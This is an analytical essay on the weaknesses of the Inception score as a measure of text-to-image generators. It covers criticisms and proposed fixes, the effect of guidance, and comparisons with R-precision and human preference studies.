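1. Take a starting image and choose one of the 1,000 labels.
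2. Work out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the probability of that label.
3. Change every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that raises it.
4. Do this 100 times, then go on to the next image with the next label.

Altering random noise in this way gave an Inception score of 986. Altering pictures from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 gave 900, but the results looked no more natural than the originals. The best generators in the literature scored around 10 at the time.

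The experiment shows convincingly that the classifier can assign labels with near certainty to images that do not show the things named. It is weaker evidence about indirect optimisation, such as picking the best of twenty trained generators, because that gives much less control over the pixels. Barratt and Sharma expect the effect across the research community to be significant only if people go on optimising the score for a long time.

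**Researchers don't report overfitting.** A generator that memorised a suitable part of its training photographs would get an excellent score by reproducing them. Barratt and Sharma therefore want every reported score to come with separate evidence that the generator does more than copy. Zhang and colleagues had already checked this for StackGAN. For each generated image, they found the most similar training photographs and judged by eye that these shared some characteristics with it but were essentially different.

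### Where the objection about text comes from

In December 2016, thirteen months before Barratt and Sharma's note, Zhang and colleagues warned that the Inception score cannot reflect whether images fit their captions. In November 2017, the paper on AttnGAN, a generator that links single words of the caption to regions of the image, repeated the warning in almost the same words. To address the problem, it also proposed R-precision, which measures how often a generated image retrieves its own caption from a list.

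The note had some influence on later work on text-to-image generation, but not on this point. Hinz and colleagues cite it twice, first to support the general remark that the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones, have "known weaknesses". A few paragraphs later, they object that neither measure takes the caption into account, but they cite no source for that objection.

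Hinz and colleagues' second citation of Barratt and Sharma's note comes closer to a misattribution. They write that earlier work had found the Inception score to be open to gaming and probably the least meaningful score for text-to-image generation, citing the note and a paper by Li and colleagues on Obj-GAN, another text-to-image generator. The note supports the claim about gaming but not the one about text-to-image generation, which it never mentions.

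Other papers reach similar conclusions without citing Barratt and Sharma for them. *DTGAN* (2020), which presents a generator for birds and everyday scenes, leaves the score out on MS-COCO because it fails to evaluate image quality there and can be "saturated, even over-fitted". The paper credits this observation to two other papers about generators. *TISE*, which proposes a repair of the score, does not cite Barratt and Sharma's note. *Evaluating Text to Image Synthesis* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024), a survey of measures for text-to-image generation, places the score among those that use only images and states without a citation that these measures ignore the text.

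None of these few papers credits Barratt and Sharma with the objection about text. Someone may well have done so elsewhere, but that would be a mistake, because their note contains no such argument.

### What the criticisms mean for captioned scenes

Most of the five criticisms are more serious for text-to-image generators, although none is about text. For example, Barratt and Sharma advise matching the classifier to the dataset. Zhang and colleagues had done roughly this for birds and flowers by fine-tuning the network. For MS-COCO they kept ImageNet's labels, and many MS-COCO captions describe things that have no ImageNet label.

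Hinz and colleagues searched the captions of the MS-COCO validation set, about 200,000 of them, for words that name an object. They found 61,586 captions with words such as "man", "woman" or "child", and 3,866 with "giraffe". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include a few narrow ones for people, such as scuba diver and bridegroom, but none for people in general and none for giraffes. If the caption is "a giraffe next to a fence" and the generator draws exactly that, the classifier has no correct label for the giraffe. Whether the picture raises or lowers the score then depends on which wrong labels the classifier assigns.

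The score may also be more sensitive to the network's weights here. In the comparison of the two Inception v3 networks, the gap was three times as large for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet. This suggests that the choice of network matters more when the images don't fit the labels, although two datasets are weak evidence. Published differences between text-to-image generators can be much smaller than these gaps. On birds, Zhang and colleagues report 3.70 for StackGAN and 3.62 for GAWWN, an earlier generator that also requires the bird's location as input. Another equally accurate bird classifier could plausibly reverse this difference of about 2%.

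Choosing settings by the Inception score is a particular problem when images must match a text, because the score ignores the text. AttnGAN's training includes a term that rewards images for matching their captions, and its developers increased the weight of that term until the Inception score on held-out data began to fall. The score therefore limited how strongly the generator learned to follow the captions. Raising the score can also be quite easy. Hinz and colleagues cite an observation by Li and colleagues that increasing the batch size, the number of images per training step, towards the end of training is enough.

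The Inception score ignores the caption, which matters most when a program memorises images. Real photographs from MS-COCO score 34.88, so a program that ignored its caption and returned a random photograph from the collection would score about 35. That is four times StackGAN's 8.45, though almost none of the program's pictures would match their captions. The check for copied photographs that Barratt and Sharma demand would detect this program, but not one that ignored its caption and invented new scenes of the same quality.

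### Two repairs

Barratt and Sharma propose a revised score that deals with the second criticism. They drop the exponential and compute the average label distribution $\hat p(y)$ once, over all $N$ images:

$$S(G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x^{(i)}) \,\|\, \hat p(y)\big)$$

The result no longer depends on the number of groups, because the average divergence from one fixed distribution is the same no matter how the images are batched. It can also be interpreted directly as the mutual information between image and label. The score of 9.91 for a single group becomes $\ln 9.91$, or about 2.29.

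The revision simplifies the calculation but changes little else. $S(G)$ is the logarithm of the ordinary score computed with one group, and logarithms preserve order, so both scores rank any list of generators identically. The estimate also still depends on the total number of images and tends to be slightly too low, although Barratt and Sharma call their estimator unbiased. This happens because the identity for groups applies to the whole sample too, so the images' predicted label distributions are on average closer to their own mean than to the generator's true label distribution.

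*TISE* changes the classifier's probabilities instead. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its top label a probability of 0.8. The bird classifier that researchers had used for the Inception score was poorly calibrated. *TISE* corrects it with temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

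$$p_T(k|x) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/T)}$$

The score computed from the new probabilities is called IS\*. For the birds, $T$ is 0.598. A value below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, so the classifier had been less confident than its accuracy justified.

*TISE* includes a counterexample to show that calibration matters. A generator whose birds look unrealistic gets an Inception score of 5.12, while one with better pictures gets 4.78. IS\* reverses the order, giving the first generator 13.05 and the second 15.13.

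Such a reversal is possible because temperature scaling adjusts the class probabilities for each image separately rather than rescaling the final score. Suppose a classifier has four bird species and two generators both cover them evenly. One generator produces hybrids, for which the classifier gives two species a probability of 0.5 each. The other produces recognisable birds, for which the classifier gives the right species 0.75 and each of the others 0.083. With $T = 0.598$, the 0.75 rises to 0.93, while the hybrids' probabilities stay at 0.5.

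| Pictures | IS | $S(G)$ | IS\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| hybrids | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| recognisable birds | 1.73 | 0.55 | 2.87 |

The Inception score and $S(G)$ both rank the hybrids first, while IS\* ranks the recognisable birds first. Calibration improves the ranking in this example, and the counterexample in *TISE* suggests that it can do so in practice too. However, a single counterexample doesn't show how often the uncalibrated score gets the order wrong.

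Neither repair uses the caption. $S(G)$ uses the same label probabilities as the original score, and the probabilities in IS\* depend only on the image and one constant, so shuffling the captions would not change any of the six numbers in the table. IS\* can distinguish a recognisable bird from a hybrid, but it does not measure whether the bird matches the caption.

Calibration does not solve the problem of scenes with several objects either. On MS-COCO, real photographs get an IS\* of 51.25, and two of the generators that *TISE* compares score higher. *TISE* uses IS\* only to measure realism and relies on other measures for the match with the text.

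## Can a high score still be indirect evidence of agreement?

The Inception score cannot measure text-image agreement, but the two could still be correlated. If generators that produce images matching their captions also tend to produce clear and varied images, a high score is some evidence of good agreement.

### The argument from unseen species

Cristian Bodnar's undergraduate report, *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, makes the best case for this. It relies on the way researchers divide the bird and flower collections. No species appears in both the training set and the test set, and the captions describe colours and shapes without naming the species. The argument goes like this:

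1. The classifier learns to recognise the test species.
2. The generator has never seen these species or their captions.
3. To score high, the generator must draw pictures that resemble the test species.
4. It can only do this if it has learned from other species what phrases like "a long, pointy beak" look like, and applies that to the new captions.

Bodnar concludes that the score measures agreement as well as image quality.

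The captions are the generator's only information about the test species. A generator that ignored them would draw the species it knew from training, and a classifier without labels for those species might well be unsure. Following the captions could therefore raise the score, and the score might correlate with agreement across generators.

The score still doesn't measure agreement. An image can resemble one of the test species without matching its caption, and a set of excellent bird images would keep its score even if every caption were wrong. A generator that uses captions well enough to draw unseen species is unlikely to mix them up completely, but it could get many details wrong, and we couldn't tell from the score how many.

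The third step is doubtful as well. The classifier must divide its probability among its labels whatever the picture shows, so it can confidently label a test species as a similar-looking training species. In *TISE*, the generator of unrealistic birds scored 5.12, while eight ordinary generators scored between 2.73 and 4.78 and real photographs of birds scored 24.16. But the argument is about what a generator must do to get a high score, and none of these generators came close to one.

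The argument also requires a classifier that can recognize the test species. According to one published account, the classifiers supplied with StackGAN were trained on the training species instead. With such a classifier, a generator could score well by reproducing birds from its training data, even if the captions describe different birds.

Bodnar's own results don't fit his conclusion well. His best flower generator outscored his version of StackGAN, but he judged from side-by-side pictures that it matched the text slightly worse. For a caption about thin pink petals, the generator's small version drew a few flowers without any pink. This is one person's impression from a few captions, but he was defending the score.

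### Turning up the matching loss

A better test changes how strongly a generator learns to match its captions and leaves the rest alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, ran such an experiment on birds. Their generator learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_G + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss. The second uses an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors. It is small if each picture in a batch of 50 matches its own caption better than the other 49 captions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

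The researchers reported the Inception score and R-precision for several values of $\lambda$. R-precision is the share of generated images that retrieve their own caption from a list with 99 wrong ones, so guessing would give 1%.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Inception score | R-precision |
|---|---|---|
| no matching loss | 3.98 ± 0.04 | 10.4% ± 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.19 ± 0.06 | 16.6% ± 4.8 |
| 1 | 4.35 ± 0.05 | 35.0% ± 4.0 |
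| 5 | 4.35 ± 0.04 | 58.7% ± 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.29 ± 0.05 | 63.9% ± 4.9 |

Up to a weight of 1, the Inception score and R-precision both rise, as we would expect from Bodnar's argument, although the top row also uses a different text encoder, so the first step changes more than the weight. Between 1 and 5, R-precision gains the most, almost 24 percentage points, while the Inception score does not change. Between 5 and 10, the two move in opposite directions. The Inception score therefore helps to distinguish a generator that hardly uses its captions from one that uses them moderately, but it cannot distinguish moderate use from good use.

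Xu and colleagues used the Inception score to choose a weight of 5. At that weight, 41% of the pictures failed to retrieve their caption, compared with 36% at a weight of 10. Choosing 10 would have raised R-precision by five points, removing about one in eight of these failures, and lowered the Inception score by 0.06 points. Both differences are about as large as the reported spreads, so the loss in R-precision from choosing 5 is uncertain. It could also be larger, because the table stops at 10 and R-precision was still rising.

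The Inception score also affected which R-precision was reported, because each row gives the generator's best Inception score and the R-precision that went with it. Stopping training at a different point might have given better agreement between text and images.

The researchers used this procedure for a sensible reason, to protect image quality. But it only makes sense if the score and agreement can diverge. The score started to fall while the match with the captions was still improving, which should not have happened if a high score were good evidence of agreement.

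### Eight bird generators

Comparing different generators is closer to how researchers use the score. *TISE* tested eight on CUB, using their developers' released code and trained weights, along with AttnGAN++, its own improved version of AttnGAN. "CL" marks versions trained with contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart.

| Generator | Inception score | R-precision | FID (lower is better) |
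|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-INT-CLS | 2.73 | 3.83% | 194.41 |
| StackGAN++ | 4.10 | 13.57% | 27.40 |
| AttnGAN | 4.32 | 65.30% | 24.27 |
| AttnGAN + CL | 4.45 | 60.82% | 17.96 |
| DM-GAN | 4.68 | 76.25% | 15.52 |
| DF-GAN | 4.77 | 42.95% | 16.46 |
| DM-GAN + CL | 4.77 | 69.80% | 14.57 |
| AttnGAN++ | 4.78 | 77.31% | 15.01 |

The table appears to support the defence. Of the 28 possible pairs of these generators, one has equal Inception scores. In 22 of the other 27, the generator with the higher Inception score also has the higher R-precision.

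Most of this success comes from GAN-INT-CLS and StackGAN++, the two oldest designs, which are worse than all the others on both measures. Without them, the generator with the higher Inception score also has the higher R-precision in 9 of 14 pairs, and chance alone would give 7. The clearest failure is DF-GAN, which has a higher Inception score than AttnGAN (4.77 against 4.32) but a much lower R-precision (43% against 65%). The score therefore helps least when a researcher is choosing between two recent systems.

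However, R-precision comparisons have a serious confound. The metric needs an image encoder and a text encoder, and researchers usually use the pair that AttnGAN trains against. AttnGAN and its descendants, such as DM-GAN, are therefore trained to match images to captions according to the same encoders that later score them. DF-GAN does not train on this matching loss, so some of its deficit may come from that difference in training and not from a weaker match to the captions. The same confound affects the AttnGAN experiment, since a larger $\lambda$ gives the matching loss more weight.

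The contrastive versions offer a somewhat fairer comparison because all four generators belong to the AttnGAN family. Adding contrastive learning to AttnGAN raised the Inception score from 4.32 to 4.45 and lowered R-precision by more than four points. Adding it to DM-GAN raised the score from 4.68 to 4.77 and lowered R-precision by more than six points. The confound may remain, though, since contrastive learning can also change the encoders a generator trains with.

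The confound weakens the case against the Inception score without providing evidence for it. If the gains in R-precision are real, the score did not reflect many of them. If they are not, these experiments contain no trustworthy measurement of agreement, so the 22 pairs in which the two measures concur do not support the score either.

### Guidance raises both numbers

Guidance can raise both the Inception score and agreement, which makes it a common cause of the two. Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise, taking the caption or class into account, and guidance increases the influence of that caption or class on the image.

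The original version comes from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). At every step, a classifier works out how to change the picture so that the requested class becomes more probable, and the model moves the picture that way. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, do without the classifier. Their network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture $z$ twice, once with the condition $c$ and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

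$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

With $w = 0$ there is no guidance, and a larger $w$ gives the condition more influence. Both versions aim, roughly, to draw pictures from the distribution

$$\tilde p(x|c) \propto p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^w$$

The extra factor favours pictures from which one could easily guess the condition. Ho and Salimans point out that the Inception score rewards such pictures "by design". (Salimans had also led the work that introduced the score.)

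Suppose, for example, that a model draws dogs and cats on request, in equal numbers. A classifier gives the animal in a clear picture a probability of 0.9, and gives each animal 0.5 when the picture is unclear. Without guidance, 60% of the pictures clearly show the requested animal, 33% are unclear and 7% clearly show the other one. Applying the formula gives the middle two rows below. The last row also uses no guidance, but someone discards all the unclear pictures without looking at the captions.

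| Method | Clear and right | Unclear | Clear and wrong | IS | Mean probability of the requested animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 60% | 33% | 7% | 1.28 | 71% |
| guidance, $w = 1$ | 76% | 23% | 1% | 1.33 | 80% |
| guidance, $w = 3$ | 91% | 9% | 0% | 1.40 | 87% |
| unclear pictures discarded | 90% | 0% | 10% | 1.44 | 82% |

When only guidance changes, a higher score means better agreement. Discarding unclear pictures gives the highest score of all, but agreement is worse than with strong guidance because one picture in ten then clearly shows the wrong animal. We can therefore infer agreement from a score only if we know what raised it.

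In real models the effect of guidance on the score is very large. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures of ImageNet classes at each strength, and these are some of their results for images of 128 by 128 pixels:

| Guidance $w$ | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 7.27 |
| 0.3 | 158 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 298 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 421 | 21.53 |

Beyond a small amount of guidance, FID gets worse while the Inception score keeps rising. The pictures also become less varied, but the score can still rise because it only measures variety across labels. If the model generates all 1,000 classes equally often, it can draw nearly the same malamute every time without lowering the overall spread of labels, and each picture gets a clearer label, which raises the score.

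Classifier guidance raised the Inception score, which led to the suspicion that it was only using one classifier to fool another. Ho and Salimans got the same pattern with guidance that used no classifier, so this is unlikely to be the general explanation.

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects for captions on MS-COCO. As classifier-free guidance increased, the Inception score rose and FID worsened. People also compared pairs of pictures and chose the one that fitted the caption better. Guidance raised the model's score on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, from −106 to 111. That gap corresponds to a guided picture beating an unguided one about 78% of the time. When people judged realism, the guided picture won about 73% of the time.

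Other papers confirm that guidance improves agreement, but they do not report the Inception score alongside it. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which presents Google's generator Imagen, calls guidance a key contributor to strong image-text alignment. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), guidance raises the CLIP score on MS-COCO from 0.278 to 0.306. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption according to CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on matching images and texts.

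The best recent evidence that a high score can indirectly indicate agreement comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model by Swapping Its Tokens*. They compared four guidance methods that need no text. Each steers the picture away from what a deliberately damaged copy of the model's computation would produce. Their own method, SSG, damages the computation by swapping parts of the network's internal representation of the picture. They tested the methods on the image generator SDXL, with captions from MS-COCO and without captions.

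| Guidance | IS with captions | CLIP score | IS without captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.31 | 0.281 | 9.08 |
| SAG | 22.95 | 0.295 | 8.77 |
| SEG | 27.16 | 0.302 | 12.53 |
| PAG | 29.70 | 0.306 | 13.59 |
| SSG | 34.63 | 0.313 | 16.44 |

With captions, the Inception score and the CLIP score rank all five rows in the same order, possibly because both rise with picture quality. SSG raises the Inception score by about 80% even without text (last column), so most of the gain with captions probably comes from better pictures in general. A better picture of a bus is easier for both the classifier and CLIP to recognise as a bus. Agreement can improve along with quality, but we can't tell from a higher Inception score whether it did.

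All five rows use the same generator and the same captions, which is the best case for using the score as indirect evidence of agreement. The link between score and agreement was much weaker among the bird generators, which differ in design and training.

### Where researchers still report the score

In recent papers, the Inception score appears mostly in tests of class-conditional generators on ImageNet. Several papers test both class-conditional and text-to-image generators and use different measures for each.

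| Paper | Measures for ImageNet classes | Measures for captions |
|---|---|---|
| *SCALE* (2026) | FID, IS, precision, recall | FID, CLIP score, four models of human preference or taste, a human study |
| *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) | FID, IS, a variant of FID | FID, CLIP score, two models of human preference or taste |
| Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* | FID, IS, class accuracy, precision, recall | FID, CLIP score |

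Precision here measures how realistic the generated pictures are compared with real ones, and recall measures how much of the real pictures' variety they cover. The split is not universal. The comparison of text-free guidance on SDXL still reports the Inception score for captioned images, but it uses that score to measure diversity and the CLIP score to measure agreement. A handful of papers, most of them about guidance, cannot show how common each practice is, but none of them uses the Inception score as evidence that pictures match their captions.

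The Inception score suits ImageNet much better than it suits captions, because the classifier's labels are the classes the generator has to draw and most pictures have one main object. A generator that draws every class clearly and correctly will get a high score, while one that leaves out classes or draws blurred objects will score lower.

Even there, the score is only indirect evidence that a generator draws the requested class. Chen and colleagues report it next to class accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier recognises as the requested class. They tested four ways of guiding two generators, with 10,000 pictures for each combination:

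| Guidance | DiT-XL/2: IS | DiT-XL/2: accuracy | EDM2-S: IS | EDM2-S: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 224.18 | 84.91% | 209.66 | 88.59% |
| C²FG | 238.99 | 86.25% | 209.39 | 88.41% |
| interval | 233.24 | 85.23% | 218.13 | 89.60% |
| their method | 240.32 | 85.74% | 222.97 | 90.06% |

Inception score and accuracy rank the methods in the same order for EDM2-S, and for DiT-XL/2 they differ only on which method is best. But every version of DiT-XL/2 has a higher Inception score and a lower accuracy than every version of EDM2-S, so a reader who had only the Inception scores would have picked the generator that draws the wrong class more often. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because Chen and colleagues used different evaluation software for the two generators.

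The score also depends heavily on the number of pictures. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test of their method on EDM2-S with 50,000 pictures, the Inception score rose from 223 to 290 with the same generator. This fits the score's downward bias in small samples. Accuracy hardly changed, from 90.06% to 89.94%.

Anyone who computes the Inception score for an ImageNet generator already has the classifier's probabilities for every picture. To measure class accuracy as well, they only need to check how often the top label matches the requested class.

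## Does the score rank generators as people do?

Automatic measures of agreement such as R-precision have their own problems, so a more direct test is to show people a caption with pictures from several generators and let them choose. Several papers report both these choices and Inception scores. In StackGAN's 2016 study, both ranked the generators in the same order, but from 2019 on, people often preferred generators with lower scores.

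### Ten raters for StackGAN

Zhang and colleagues asked ten people to rank StackGAN's pictures against those of one or two earlier generators. Each generator produced five pictures per caption, using 50 captions for each test species of bird and flower and 4,000 captions from MS-COCO. A generator that always came first would have an average rank of 1.

| Collection | Generator | Inception score | Average human rank |
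|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GAN-INT-CLS | 2.88 | 2.81 |
| CUB | GAWWN | 3.62 | 1.99 |
| CUB | StackGAN | 3.70 | 1.37 |
| Oxford-102 | GAN-INT-CLS | 2.66 | 1.87 |
| Oxford-102 | StackGAN | 3.20 | 1.13 |
| MS-COCO | GAN-INT-CLS | 7.88 | 1.89 |
| MS-COCO | StackGAN | 8.45 | 1.11 |

The score ranks the generators in the same order as the raters do in all three collections. This is only weak evidence for the score, because if the two rankings were unrelated, they would still match by chance about once in 24 times (one in six for the three bird generators, and one in two for the pair in each of the other collections).

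However, the differences in score aren't proportional to the differences in human ranking. On birds, GAWWN scores 0.74 higher than GAN-INT-CLS, and its average rank is 0.82 better. StackGAN scores only 0.08 higher than GAWWN, but people clearly preferred it, ranking it 0.62 better on average.

A tiny gap in the Inception score is no reason to expect people to be indifferent between two generators. But a large difference in how people rank them doesn't prove that the score got the size of the improvement wrong. A rank records how often people prefer a picture, not how strongly, so a slight improvement that everyone notices can change the ranks a lot.

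The paper also doesn't say what criterion the raters used to rank the results, though they saw the captions. GAN-INT-CLS generates images of 64 by 64 pixels, GAWWN 128 by 128 and StackGAN 256 by 256. A rater who ignored the captions and always preferred the more detailed image would have produced the same order.

### Five generators and 10,000 choices

Hinz and colleagues used five generators to generate one picture each for 5,000 captions from MS-COCO. They explicitly asked 200 participants on Mechanical Turk to choose which of a caption's five pictures, shown in random order, depicted it best. Each caption appeared twice, which gave 10,000 choices.

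The paper that reports this comparison also introduces one of the five generators, OP-GAN, which handles the objects in a scene separately from the background. AttnGAN-OP is an earlier, simpler version of the same idea. The last column of the table, SOA-C, is based on how often an object detector finds the object that the caption names.

| Generator | Share of choices | Inception score | FID (lower is better) | R-precision | SOA-C |
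|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 25.17% | 27.88 | 24.70 | 89.01% | 35.85% |
| DM-GAN | 22.42% | 32.32 | 27.34 | 91.87% | 33.44% |
| Obj-GAN | 20.96% | 24.09 | 36.52 | 87.84% | 27.14% |
| AttnGAN | 16.80% | 23.61 | 33.10 | 83.80% | 25.88% |
| AttnGAN-OP | 14.65% | 24.76 | 33.35 | 82.44% | 25.46% |
| *Rank correlation with the choices* | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

DM-GAN has the highest Inception score, 16% above OP-GAN's, but people chose OP-GAN slightly more often. OP-GAN received 53% of the choices that went to one of these two generators. The disagreement is clearer for AttnGAN-OP, which ranks third by Inception score and last by human choice.

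The last row, which one can calculate from the published figures, shows how well each measure reproduces the human order. It uses Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of generators and $d$ is the difference between a generator's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For the Inception score, AttnGAN-OP is two places off and the other four generators are one place off. The squares add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$.

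Five generators are too few to establish much. Of their 120 possible orders, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the human order, so a measure that ranked generators at random would do at least as well as the Inception score about one time in six. The same count is 14 for FID, five for R-precision and one for SOA-C. The Inception scores of the three weaker generators are close together. If AttnGAN-OP and Obj-GAN, which are 0.67 points apart, changed places, the Inception score's correlation with the human order would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

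Hinz and colleagues conclude that the Inception score predicts human choices worst and that FID and SOA predict them best. The table supports the conclusion about the Inception score, though with only five generators. The claim about FID is doubtful because R-precision has a higher correlation with human choices. FID puts the top two generators in the right order, which R-precision doesn't, but it ranks Obj-GAN last when people ranked it third.

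The perfect result for SOA-C also calls for some caution, because Hinz and colleagues proposed both the measure and the winning generator. They designed both OP-GAN and SOA around their belief that individual objects matter most. The participants made their own choices, but a comparison that includes a generator built around objects may favour a measure that counts them. A variant of SOA that averages over pictures instead of kinds of object has a correlation of 0.9.

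### The highest score and the fewest votes

Liang, Pei and Lu (2019), in *CPGAN*, presented a generator with an Inception score of 52.73 on MS-COCO, where real photographs get about 35. They also asked 100 people to vote for the best-quality pictures for 50 captions. CP-GAN received 63.73% of the votes, AttnGAN (Inception score 25.89) 28.33% and StackGAN (8.45) 7.94%. As Liang and colleagues point out, the score ranks the three generators in the same order as the votes. But both competitors were at least two years old, and the gaps in the score were very large.

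CP-GAN did much worse against newer generators. Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared it with SD-GAN, OP-GAN and their own generator, XMC-GAN. For each of 1,000 captions, five people ranked the four pictures, once by realism and once by how well they matched the caption. They saw the pictures in random order, without the generators' names.

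| Generator | Inception score | FID | Ranked first for realism | Ranked first for caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN | 30.45 | 9.33 | 77.3% | 74.1% |
| OP-GAN | 27.88 | 24.70 | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| SD-GAN | 35.69 | 29.35 | less than OP-GAN | less than OP-GAN |
| CP-GAN | 52.73 | 55.82 | less than OP-GAN | less than OP-GAN |

The two generators with the lowest Inception scores took the first two places. The rank correlation between the score and the votes on caption match is −0.6 or −0.8, depending on which of the other two generators came third. This comparison has only four generators, even fewer than the one with five, and the researchers again built the winner themselves. Still, the winner's lead of 74% to less than 10% is hard to explain away, and its Inception score was far lower.

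CP-GAN's individual pictures must have looked worse to the raters, even though the Inception network could classify them clearly. The raters saw only one picture per generator for each caption, so they could hardly notice repetition, and perfect pictures would have won their votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CP-GAN may owe its high score to repeating one perfect picture per class, which the formula doesn't penalise, but this can't be the whole explanation.

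SOA matched the human order perfectly in the earlier study, but it also fails to match it here, giving CP-GAN an SOA-C of 77.02%, compared with 50.94% for XMC-GAN. One likely reason is that CP-GAN's training uses the same object detector as SOA.

### DALL-E and CogView

DALL-E and CogView belong to a different family of generators. They compress each picture into a grid of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual building blocks, and learn to predict these tokens one by one from the caption. Both did poorly on the Inception score but very well in human evaluations.

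*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) compared DALL-E with DF-GAN. For each caption, five people voted on which of the two pictures matched it better and which was more realistic. The majority chose DALL-E's picture as the better match 93.3% of the time and as the more realistic 90.0% of the time. The paper shows the Inception scores only as curves. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) read the values off those curves in *CogView* as 17.9 for DALL-E and 18.7 for DF-GAN.

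The difference between these scores is small, so the score's main fault is failing to reflect a large improvement, rather than getting the order wrong. DALL-E also had an advantage in the vote on captions, because it generated 512 pictures for each caption and a version of CLIP picked the one that matched best. The Inception score was computed on selected pictures too. When Ramesh and colleagues let CLIP choose from more candidates, the Inception score rose, with little further gain beyond 32. The score and agreement can therefore improve together within one generator, as with guidance, even when the score is a poor way to compare that generator with another.

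Ramesh and colleagues also found that blurring the pictures can change the ranking. DALL-E's compression loses fine detail, so they blurred every generator's pictures by the same amount and recomputed the scores. Among the four generators they compared, including AttnGAN and DM-GAN, DALL-E had the lowest Inception score without blurring but the highest with a blur radius of two pixels or more. A slight blur hardly affects whether a picture shows "a man riding a horse", so DALL-E's low score probably had more to do with fine detail than with what its pictures showed.

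Ding and colleagues' human study compared DM-GAN with CogView, AttnGAN and DF-GAN. For each of 50 MS-COCO captions, raters saw pictures from all four models, along with the real photograph after it had gone through CogView's compression. They rated clarity, texture and relevance to the caption, gave an overall rating and chose the best picture. After discarding careless or incomplete answers, the researchers had 59 raters and 2,950 choices.

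People chose the compressed photographs 59.53% of the time and CogView's images 37.02%, which leaves about 3.5% for the three GANs together. CogView had the lowest Inception score of the four generators, 18.2. DM-GAN had the highest, 32.2, but came last in human preference.

CogView undoubtedly won, but DM-GAN's last place is uncertain because the three GANs were chosen only about 100 times in total, and a few careless clicks could change their order. In the much larger study by Hinz and colleagues, people chose DM-GAN clearly more often than AttnGAN. Human rankings can therefore differ from one another too, especially for generators that hardly anyone prefers.

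The follow-up paper, *CogView2* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), compares the same generator design before and after fine-tuning on MS-COCO. Fine-tuning raised the Inception score from 22.4 to 25.2 and improved FID from 24.0 to 17.5, but raters liked the fine-tuned version less. The researchers suspect that it may have picked up the crowded scenes of MS-COCO, while the raters preferred pictures of a single subject. If so, that would also explain why FID, which measures resemblance to MS-COCO here, improved.

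The same study included LAFITE, a generator with an Inception score of 26.0. The raters preferred the original CogView2 to LAFITE in every respect, including relevance to the caption.

### Evaluating each image with its own caption

Ding and colleagues use DM-GAN's result to argue for a different kind of measure. The Inception score and FID, they write, were designed for generators that take no text and mostly draw single objects, whereas text-to-image generation should be evaluated "pair-by-pair". They propose the caption loss, which uses a version of CogView that they fine-tuned to write captions for pictures. For a picture $x$ and a caption of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ (words or pieces of words), it is

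$$\mathrm{CapLoss}(x,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(t_i \,|\, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is low if the caption is easy to predict from the picture. Unlike the Inception score, it generally changes when someone shuffles the captions.

A measure of agreement has to use the pairs of text and image, but DM-GAN's poor result does not show this. DM-GAN could have lost because its images looked bad, whether or not they matched the text.

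The caption loss itself has only weak support from this study. It is 2.43 for CogView, 2.87 for DM-GAN, 3.01 for AttnGAN and 3.09 for DF-GAN. CogView comes first, as it did with the raters, but DM-GAN comes second, and the raters put it last. CogView also had an unfair advantage on this measure, because the researchers generated 60 pictures per caption and kept the one with the lowest caption loss.

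### Quality or agreement?

People who judged realism and caption match separately gave almost the same answers to both questions. XMC-GAN came first in 77.3% of the rankings for realism and 74.1% of those for caption match, and DALL-E won 90.0% of its comparisons for realism and 93.3% for caption match. Perhaps these generators were better at both. But raters may give a sharp picture credit for matching its caption, or find nothing in a blurred one to compare with the text. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

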